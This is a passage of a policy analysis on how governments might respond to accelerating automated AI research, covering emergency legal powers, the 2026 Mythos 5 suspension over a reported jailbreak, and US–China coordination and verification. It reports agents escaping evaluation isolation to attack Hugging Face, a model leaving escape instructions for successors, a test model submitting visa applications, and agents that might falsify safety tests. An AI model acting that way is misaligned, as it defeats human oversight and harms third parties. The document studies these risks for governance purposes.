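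With directed compute, the government decides how some of the chips are used. The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers and allocate materials, services and facilities. He must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. Officials could plausibly use the Act to reserve data centres for finding and repairing software flaws. Using it to keep chips idle would require a much broader reading of the law. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

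No statute clearly provides for a compelled pause on some or all frontier AI development. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions, but only to deal with a threat from abroad, so it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model at home. It also bars controls on "informational materials", a limit that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers relevant to AI models.

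State control is the most drastic measure and the hardest to reverse. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who seized an AI company would face the same objection, and the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took.

The pause is the only one of these measures aimed directly at the pace of research, and it has one of the weakest legal foundations. If officials might need it within weeks, Congress would have to authorize it beforehand, because waiting to pass a law would delay the response.

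### What evidence each measure needs

The table gives one reasonable way to match the measures to evidence.

| Measure | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Staff time and some risk of leaks | A plausible chance of acceleration |
| Government evaluators | Disruption and exposure of trade secrets | The same, plus company claims that outsiders cannot check |
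| Security for weights | Money and slower work, though protection against theft remains useful | One credible estimate that progress has nearly doubled, or a model too dangerous to lose |
| Restricted access | Lost sales and interrupted work for customers | Repeatable tests showing that a particular model gives dangerous help despite its safeguards |
| Directed compute | Delayed products and research | Acceleration at several leading companies and a specific threat to defend against |
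| Compelled pause | Months of lost research and perhaps a lost lead | Faster progress across successive models, and signs that staff can no longer oversee the research |
| State control | Lasting damage to companies and to political checks | A lawful pause that has failed, or a company that has lost control of its systems |

Officials can use measurements of the pace of AI progress to estimate how soon dangers might arrive, and tests and incidents to judge how dangerous a system is now. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before is a good reason to hurry, but it does not show that any particular model is dangerous. A successful attack on a model's safeguards may reveal a serious danger without providing any evidence about the pace of research.

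By that standard, the evidence available in November 2026 justified the first three measures but not a pause. METR's finding was credible and independent, and Anthropic had concluded that it met its own threshold. But METR had assessed only one company, where staff described AI mainly as an assistant. Under the decision rule's illustrative costs, stopping large training runs for several months is justified only if the chance of a fast takeoff is at least about one in three. An acceleration factor between 1.3 and 3 is not enough on its own to show that the chance is that high.

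A measure that is easy to end legally can still have lasting effects. A president can end a pause in a day, but the company does not get the lost months back, and its researchers may have left for a competitor. This is a good reason to have the last four measures expire unless officials produce new evidence for keeping them.

### Four plans for preparing

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an AI assistant makes one company's research two to three times as fast, and its successor makes it ten times as fast. Competition pushes the company to hand over more of the work to AI, even though its evaluators cannot tell whether the system is deceiving them. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom to contact. Officials have heard of intelligence explosions but rank them below threats from China and AI-enabled weapons.

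METR's range for Anthropic overlaps with the first stage of that scenario. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since METR's includes faster progress from causes other than AI.

Most of the paper's ten recommendations concern who notices an emergency and who decides what to do. Officials would interview company employees regularly and place inspectors in the companies, as nuclear regulators do. Worried employees could call a hotline staffed by people trained in AI emergencies. A preparedness unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. Formal plans could include the "red lines" that activate them, and regular drills would test the plans.

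RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) plans for a later point, when an AI system has already escaped adequate human oversight. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. It recommends that developers write and rehearse procedures for escalating an incident, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and track computing resources.

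Containment is the hardest part of the RAND plan. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and other measures may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A government that waited for an incident might therefore start too late. The RAND plan works better as the last part of a response that begins when earlier signs appear.

Fist and colleagues explain in more detail what should happen when a company crosses a threshold. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues consider "pace" vague and propose an "if-then" version. Policymakers would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and use careful analysis to set thresholds. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would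 give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work.

Suppose the threshold is 30 percent of research compute running agents that choose their own experiments, and a company reaches 40 percent. The company would move at least a quarter of that compute to either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. This approach relies on incentives, which is a weakness because a company that expects automated research to decide the race would be unlikely to give it up for a subsidy.

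The 23 recommendations prepare for that choice. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to receive at least $84 million a year and advise senior officials directly. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing power without another country's cooperation. The government would draft security guidelines for model weights and test them in one of its own facilities. These measures are meant to be useful even if research automation proves harmless, and to avoid creating an apparatus that officials are likely to misuse.

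Winter and Bullock make the general argument for this kind of preparation in *Radical Optionality*. Competent institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably act too late. But strict rules written today may regulate the wrong thing or drive development to countries with less oversight. Winter and Bullock would instead spend public money on capacity, including powers to gather information, protection for whistleblowers, staff who can test models, and definitions that regulators can update faster than Congress can amend a statute.

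They also argue that if AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost any measure that slightly improves the odds is worthwhile. This argument is too broad, because it would support a pause as readily as a hotline. Flexible powers also carry a risk beyond their expense, since an official could use them against a company he dislikes.

All four plans would give governments more information from companies and call for better protection of model weights. These two measures are the safest places to start. The plans give much less guidance on the harder question of when to begin a pause. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments identify triggers, and Fist and colleagues leave the thresholds to later analysis.

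### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created something close to an official trigger, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and gave the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models were advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a memo from the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a rejected draft allowed 90 days, while some industry officials had wanted 14.

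The order has gaps as a trigger for responding to automated AI research. Its tests measure cyber ability rather than the ability to automate AI research, and the access period is tied to a model's planned release, by which time the company may have used the model in its own research for months. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the government used compulsion anyway. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those employed by the company, from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It could not reliably sort users by nationality,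 so it disabled both models for everyone.

Officials were reacting to a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies Amazon as the source of the report. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

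The letter did not settle the matter, because it did not mention cybersecurity. Harvard Law Review reports that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals from all countries. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. At least one party had sued by 23 June.

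The government reversed the order in stages. It first let about 100 American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports. Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to it at the same stage, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, Commerce lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them.

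The episode shows that Washington can act within hours, but the available tool, an access ban, would barely slow automated research because a company's American staff could keep using the model internally. With fewer customers to serve, the company might even have more chips free for research. The ban could still hurt research by locking out foreign employees, but Rozenshtein points out that they may include the people needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

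### The case against emergency powers

The most serious objection is that emergency powers give a few officials control over a very valuable technology. Earlier in 2026, the government had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a move Rozenshtein considers legally dubious. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but Commerce had published no standard for testing that suspicion.

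Leaving companies alone carries a similar danger. Fist and colleagues warn that if a leading company's internal models get further ahead of public ones, the company could gain great economic power or an advantage in cyber operations. A law limiting emergency powers would not address that danger, which is a reason to want some public authority over the companies, but also to keep that authority narrow.

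Damage to industry is easier to observe. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents for hidden uses of the two models. Customers had built products on the models and lost access in one evening. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, since no company can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The argument is self-interested, but its technical premise is plausible, and the government did not publicly answer it.

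There is also a practical objection to relying on export law. The R Street Institute argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as a shipment of chips that inspectors can trace by serial number. Software has fewer such chokepoints. The June order worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and complied at once. The same order would achieve little once a model's weights were free to download.

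Secrecy makes all of these problems worse. According to Just Security, the government published neither the June order nor its reasons, although Bloomberg obtained the letter four days later. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). In such a review, another agency's analysts might have tested the jailbreak claim before the company shut the models down.

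Some secrecy is defensible, because attackers could learn from published cyber tests and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. But the government could keep the test questions classified and still publish the rule, the finding and the name of the official who made the finding. Cleared reviewers outside the deciding agency could check what stays classified.

These objections count mainly against broad, improvised powers. An unprepared government may still act in a crisis, using whatever law is available. Fist and colleagues fear that public opinion could turn after some AI-driven disruption and lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. A narrow statute written in calmer conditions would be safer. It could require an independent assessment, written reasons, a quick appeal and an expiry date. Anthropic itself has said that the government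 should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair legal process.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The attack began on 11 July. According to its incident report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Fist and colleagues relay a report that a model had left instructions for future models on how to escape OpenAI's containment.

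Washington took its next major step on 29 September, 11 weeks after the attack, when Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that he called morally binding. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) lists the commitments: robust internal controls to monitor what AI systems can do, internal teams to run them, an independent committee to supervise those teams, and cooperation with independent outside auditors.

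Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter at that meeting, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Counted from the meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

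The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, it discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

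The charter also proposes examining whether companies should have a legal duty to report such incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That would be a useful start, but incident reports would not necessarily include the figures that reveal automation, because a company could double its pace of research without a single breach. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. The June order partly supports her objection, since the government's legal position was weakest where Congress had not acted.

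The task force also has to balance caution and speed. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). An official who believes this will want stronger evidence before slowing American companies.

On 3 December, members of the task force met the accord's signatories to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as present. By 31 December, each company was to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum internal standards in place and hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

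In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee to study how AI more advanced than today's might develop and how the military should adopt and govern it. The committee's report to Congress is due in early 2027. The committee could help the military plan for a fast takeoff, but its mandate concerns the Pentagon's own use of AI and gives it no power over private laboratories.

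### What prompted each step

| Step in 2026 | Likely prompt | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June: order on cyber testing | Cyber abilities of new models | No |
| 12 June: access suspension | Reported jailbreak of a new model | Yes |
| Late June: request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 | Abilities of a new model | No |
| 29 September: White House accord | Probably recent incidents and warnings from executives | No |
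| 4 October: Super Intelligence Force | Meeting with executives and wider concern about AI risks | No |
| 3 December: deadlines under the accord | Putting the accord into practice | No |

The link between the Hugging Face attack and the accord is an inference from the timing and from the December commitment about unexpected access, which describes what OpenAI's agents did. The triggers for the June measures are clearer because officials and companies described them at the time.

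The middle column does not list measured acceleration. The first five steps came before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so officials could not have relied on it, though companies had been reporting rising automation for months. By the December meeting, the assessment had been public for four weeks and Anthropic's determination for 23 days. The milestones CNA reports still concern audits and control of models. The White House statement did reassure the public that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat.

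Incidents are a poor guide to the pace of AI research. OpenAI's agents could have attacked Hugging Face even if research had been moving no faster than in 2024. Incidents and new models still influence officials more than an acceleration factor does, because an attack has a date and a victim, while METR's figure had a wide range and came with a heavily redacted report.

The attack matters to an emergency footing because it is evidence about oversight. The agents overcame their isolation, and the company took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to them. To justify compelling a pause, the government needs evidence of both faster progress and failing oversight. By November, it had some evidence of each, but the acceleration was measured at Anthropic and the largest control failure was at OpenAI. The auditors that the companies promised to hire by the end of December could look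 for both at every signatory if the task force asked them to report on the pace of research as well as the safety of the models.

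## When would the signs favour cooperation between rivals?

A pause at home binds only a government's own companies. If Washington compelled one while Chinese developers carried on, the United States would lose part of its lead and could still face the dangers of automated research from a rival's systems. A deal in which both countries slowed down might avoid that. The case for one has four premises:

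1. Automated research raises the risk of losing control of AI, and both states share that risk.
2. Neither state can safely slow down alone.
3. Each can check whether the other is keeping to a limit.
4. A deal is still possible when the signs appear.

Critics dispute all four, and the argument needs every one of them.

### A danger that both states share

Some researchers in the United States and China already agree on how automated research could go wrong. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a two-day workshop. Its contributors come from institutions including Redwood Research in California and Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China. They describe how AI agents could falsify safety experiments to hide their own faults, or use a company's chips for unauthorised research. A stolen model, or one that copied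 itself out of the company, might keep improving without a skilled team. Such a model would threaten both countries, whichever one it came from.

The people who would have to sign a deal may have other worries. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a detailed warning about AI. According to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, he saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and strategic rivalry. His examples included deepfakes and foreign intelligence agencies using AI to gather secrets. Henry Gao, a law professor quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), concluded that Beijing was entering its September talks with Washington as a rival rather than a partner in a humanitarian mission.

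Other official Chinese publications come closer to expressing a fear of losing control of AI. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, 钟 (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. On 16 November, an article in the journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers take the Chinese term to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and the article may express only the journal's own view.

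It is also unclear whether Chinese companies are in the same race. Di claims in *China's AI Strategy* that China puts specialised, practical systems ahead of speculative breakthroughs towards human-level AI. If that is right, China would give up little by accepting a limit on AI that builds AI. However, jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". It seems to him that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. People with that view would expect large gains from automated research and see little danger in it.

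### How beliefs turn a race into a coordination problem

A simple model shows why the balance between prize and danger matters so much. Suppose each of two states can either restrain its companies or let them race. If both restrain them, safe development is worth 6 to each state. The winner of a race gets 10 and the loser gets 0, but a loss of control costs each of them 10. A state that races alone is sure to win unless control is lost, and if both race, each has an even chance. Let d be the probability that any race ends in a loss of control. The average results are then:

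- racing alone: 10 × (1 − d) − 10 × d = 10 − 20d
- restraining alone: −10d
- both racing: 5 × (1 − d) − 10 × d = 5 − 15d each

The table compares two beliefs about d.

| What the states do | Winner takes all (d = 0) | Takeoff endangers both (d = 40 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | 10 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −4 for the other |
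| Both race | 5 each | −1 each |

If the winner takes all, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it 10 instead of 6 if the rival restrains its companies, and 5 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had restrained their companies. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state could rely on the other's promise of restraint without some penalty for breaking it.

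If takeoff endangers both, each state does best by copying the other. When the rival restrains its companies, a state gains 6 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. When the rival races, a state loses 1 by racing too and 4 by restraining its companies. This is a coordination problem, since both states prefer joint restraint and each needs only enough confidence that the other will choose it. With d at 40 percent, restraint is the better choice once a state thinks its rival is more than 43 percent likely to do the same. With d at 30 percent, it needs 64 percent confidence. At 20 percent or below, no amount of confidence is enough, because racing alone is at least as good for a state as joint restraint.

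In this model, the case for a deal holds if both states believe the danger, d, is somewhat above one in five. If one state thinks d is 0, it races, and the other's best reply is to race too, however great it believes the danger to be. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, reject the notion that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, but a state could reject it too and still believe the danger is high enough for a deal.

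The value of winning matters as much as the danger. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* makes the winner-takes-all case, predicting that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. If winning is worth 20 instead of 10 and joint restraint is still worth 6, a state would prefer restraining its companies alongside its rival to racing alone only if the danger exceeded 47 percent.

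A high acceleration factor is therefore ambiguous evidence, because it makes loss of control look more likely but also makes victory look bigger and closer. Signs that oversight is failing favour cooperation much more clearly. Examples include agents that sabotage safety tests and staff who can no longer explain how their company trained a model. Such evidence would have to convince both governments. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed would be hard to use for this purpose, since Chinese officials cannot see most of the data behind it. Failures found in tests the two countries had designed together would be more persuasive.

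### Plan A and Plan B

If the United States is far enough ahead, it may be able to slow down without China's agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump saying in September that the US leads by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. On that estimate, American companies could in principle pause for a year to work on safety and still be ahead.

The lead might not last that long. It is measured at China's current pace, so if automated research doubled that pace, China would close an 18-month lead in nine months. A theft of model weights could end the lead immediately. The leader also cannot know in advance how long the safety work will take.

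*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh, compares the two approaches. Marsh wrote it after working closely with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The group calls the approaches Plan A and Plan B internally.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with China | Strong, with each side able to verify it | No strong agreement |
| Where the time for safety comes from | Both countries slow down | The US builds a lead of at least a year, then spends it on automated safety research |
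| Uncooperative projects | Inspections and chip tracking | Sabotage |
| Main way it could fail | Secret projects, or a collapse of the deal | Escalation to war, or trust in AI systems that do not deserve it |

A third and a fourth plan leave the decisions to companies. In one, a single company tries to win time for safety, and in the other, several companies race with little concern for it. Marsh thinks these two plans are the most likely and Plan A the least likely. He describes the benefits loosely, but he appears to believe that Plan A would at least halve the risk of a takeover by AI or by a small group of people, compared with Plan B.

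His main argument against Plan B is that it has no good way to end. The United States could try to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that it may not be able to trust. China could anticipate either move and escalate first. The two countries could make a deal late in the race, but they would have more at stake and less reliable information, after years of producing chips as adversaries. Plan B would also make it easier for American leaders to keep the best models to themselves, on the grounds that the race required it.

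The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which was new in July 2026, describes Plan A in detail. Under the plan, the US and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls it an arms control deal at the most basic level, because joint regulation would free each country from the fear that the other was cutting corners. Growth would continue during the delay. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the economy might still double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

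The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's writers individually give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They put the odds that the deal would break down or be badly weakened in its first decade at 48 percent. Together, these figures imply a probability of about 2 to 8 percent that a deal happens and lasts a decade intact. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change on which the policy depends.

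The scenario does little to show that the two governments would agree. Poor odds are a reason not to rely on a deal, but the governments could still reasonably prepare for one, since even a deal that collapsed after five years would have given them five more years. The preparations would have to leave both countries able to defend themselves if the deal collapsed.

Some preparations work against each other. If the US improves its prospects in a race, China has more reason to want a deal and the US has less. Marsh is therefore unsure whether chip export controls help or hurt. He is more confident about steps that keep a deal possible without making a race more attractive.

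### Checking a rival's restraint

Marsh recommends two such steps. The first is a chip registry, a database of the location and owner of every powerful AI chip. American intelligence agencies could start one without China's help, because large data centres are hard to hide and give off a lot of heat. The second is equipment that makes a data centre "inference-only", meaning its chips can run approved models but not train new ones. Companies could keep earning money from their existing models, which would make them less likely to fight the deal.

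The registry would miss some chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts the share of chips that inspectors could trace at 98.5 percent. According to a summary of the Kokotajlo interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), about 99 percent of computing power is in data centres that countries could declare. If the world had 20 million AI chips, the untraced 1.5 percent would be 300,000 chips.

That might be enough for a dangerous secret project. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. On that estimate, a secret project with a hundredth of the computing power would have 200,000. They would soon run short of chips if research also needs large experiments, but otherwise they could keep improving the software out of inspectors' sight. A deal is therefore easiest to verify if computing power limits takeoff, but takeoff would then be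 slower and a deal less urgent.

An inference-only data centre has a similar weakness, because an approved model running there could still devise better algorithms for later use. A limit on automated research would therefore have to cover what the agents work on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the US and China restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Checking what agents work on would be much harder than counting the chips in a building, and inspectors might learn commercial and military secrets in the process.

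The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project in its scenario would have less than a 10 percent chance of going undetected and progressing fast enough to win. A reader of its blog replied that China could gain from cheating even if the project failed, because the agreement would have slowed America down. The estimate does omit this benefit, but the reader overlooks that China would have to accept the same limits on all of its declared chips, and so give up most of its own programme to protect a small secret one. Cheating would therefore appeal mainly to a state that expected to lose an open race.

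### Talks must start before limits are needed

Leaders will be most willing to accept a limit once the signs are alarming, but by then there may be no time left to build a way to verify compliance. Rivals therefore have to start talks in response to much earlier signs than those that would trigger a limit.

Suppose the two countries want a limit to take effect when the leading company's acceleration factor reaches 2. Astral Codex Ten estimates that verification technology is one to two years away. If developing it takes 18 months and installing it takes six more, the work has to begin two years before the trigger. METR estimated Anthropic's factor at 1.9 in October 2026, so by this schedule the work should have started around October 2024. Clymer and colleagues similarly wrote in 2025 that most of the safety practices they recommended would need over two years of preparation.

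Starting in December 2026 would still be worthwhile. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so two years of work might finish just in time. Waiting would make the task harder, because there would be more chips to find and China would make more of them itself. A registry can use sales records to find chips that American companies exported, but not chips that China made itself.

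Evidence could set off the steps in this order:

| Step | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Talks, a chip registry and work on verification | A plausible chance of acceleration |
| Exchange of data on research automation, and checks on each other's largest data centres | A credible estimate that progress has sped up at one leading company |
| Binding limits on training and automated research | Faster progress and failing oversight, shown by evidence both governments accept, and a successful trial of the verification system |

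By November 2026, the evidence was good enough for the first two steps but not the third. Marsh also recommends starting with mutual transparency and checks on large data centres, since neither would hold back the US.

The two countries could write binding limits in advance that would apply only once both saw the agreed evidence. A leader who refuses to slow down today might still sign such a deal, because it would impose no limits unless the danger grew. But each side might dispute the evidence when the time came.

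One measure of automation already has some support in both countries. Clymer and colleagues say AI has automated most of a company's research and engineering if losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, a company reaches this threshold when AI doubles its output. If output rises with the square root of staff, AI has to multiply output by only 1.4. METR's figures imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress as a whole about 1.6 times as fast, so the company may already have passed the lower threshold. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". To apply this one, a company would also have to estimate how it would perform without its AI.

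### What the parties have agreed

The record up to early December 2026 contains many warnings and very few obligations.

| Date | Step | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Scientists' red line on self-improving AI, from a meeting in Beijing | Nothing; the signatories spoke for themselves |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier letter from AI company employees | Nothing; it asks the US government to help build tools for pacing AI |
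| 12 September | Dario Amodei's essay | Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, but not to slow down alone |
| Late September | Trump and Xi's Washington summit | A dialogue by November and a channel for reporting incidents |
| 10 November | Speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Nothing new, though he expected an exchange of testing methods |
| 16 November | *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion | Nothing |
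| 19–20 November | Trump and Xi's Shenzhen meeting, and statements afterwards | Spoken assurances on military AI and "joint guardrails", with no published terms |
| Around the start of December | British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for an agreement | Britain will seek a compact during its G20 presidency in 2027 |

The scientists' red line most closely matches the problem of automated research. Clymer and colleagues describe it as a rule that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They note that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval, so perfunctory approval might satisfy the wording.

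Amodei argued in an essay that AI capabilities were outpacing safeguards. NDTV Profit reports that he proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies. Coordination among democracies might ease the rivalry between American companies, but it would not remove their stated reason for hurrying, which is fear of a Chinese lead.

The Washington summit produced the only formal channel between the two governments on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. AI research could speed up without causing any incident, so the channel would be more useful here if each government agreed to notify the other when one of its developers reached a threshold for automated research. Either government could also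 use it to explain an emergency measure that might otherwise look like the start of a rush to build more advanced AI.

Bessent said in his speech that he expected the countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common testing methods could eventually give both governments evidence that they trust. But checks tied to a model's release, as in Trump's June order, can come after months of internal use.

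A day after the Shenzhen meeting, which lasted about an hour, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or timing. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had firmly opposed regulation. Bessent said the same day that the two leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included that agreement. It concerns the use of AI in war, not in building better AI, though the same principle could apply to both.

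Burnham's appeal addresses research automation directly. He told a parliamentary committee that AI systems able to build themselves without human control were bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists the four guardrails he wants: AI that people can direct and stop, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. None would limit the speed of research. Britain could offer its testing expertise as a neutral basis for a deal, but it cannot make either main rival accept one.

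### Opposition to slowing down

Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks America is winning. In September, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was far ahead of China. He also said he did not want to open up American AI to China, which makes even mutual transparency difficult. At the Shenzhen summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called on the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

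Other Americans want to go much further than the president. In an essay on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and he urged the industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang's essay did not commit Meta to either.

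Xi's appeals for safety do not amount to support for a slowdown. Zhong wrote that the answer to AI's risks was faster governance, not a refusal to develop the technology, and criticised Europe's strict rules as bad for innovation. The November *Qiushi* article did not call for slower development either. Chen warned that countries ahead in AI may use national security as a reason to restrict technology and monopolise industry standards.

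Each side therefore suspects the other of using talk of safety to hold it back. A limit that froze both countries at their present levels would preserve the American lead, and Beijing could take it as confirmation of Chen's warning. If the limit let China catch up first, the United States would give up the advantage that Trump has promised to keep. Chips make the disagreement worse, because Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. Beijing would then be negotiating limits on computing power while Washington was already trying to limit China's.

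## When would the signs tempt a state to coerce a rival?

Rivals that cannot agree on a limit may try to impose one on each other. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but neither country is confirmed to have sabotaged the other's AI research. Predictions about when they might do so rest on theory, a few tabletop exercises and the history of attacks on nuclear programmes.

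### Why promises from a rising rival fail

War harms both sides, so two states should usually have some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to reach an agreement. A state that is gaining power cannot bind itself to keep today's promises once it is stronger.

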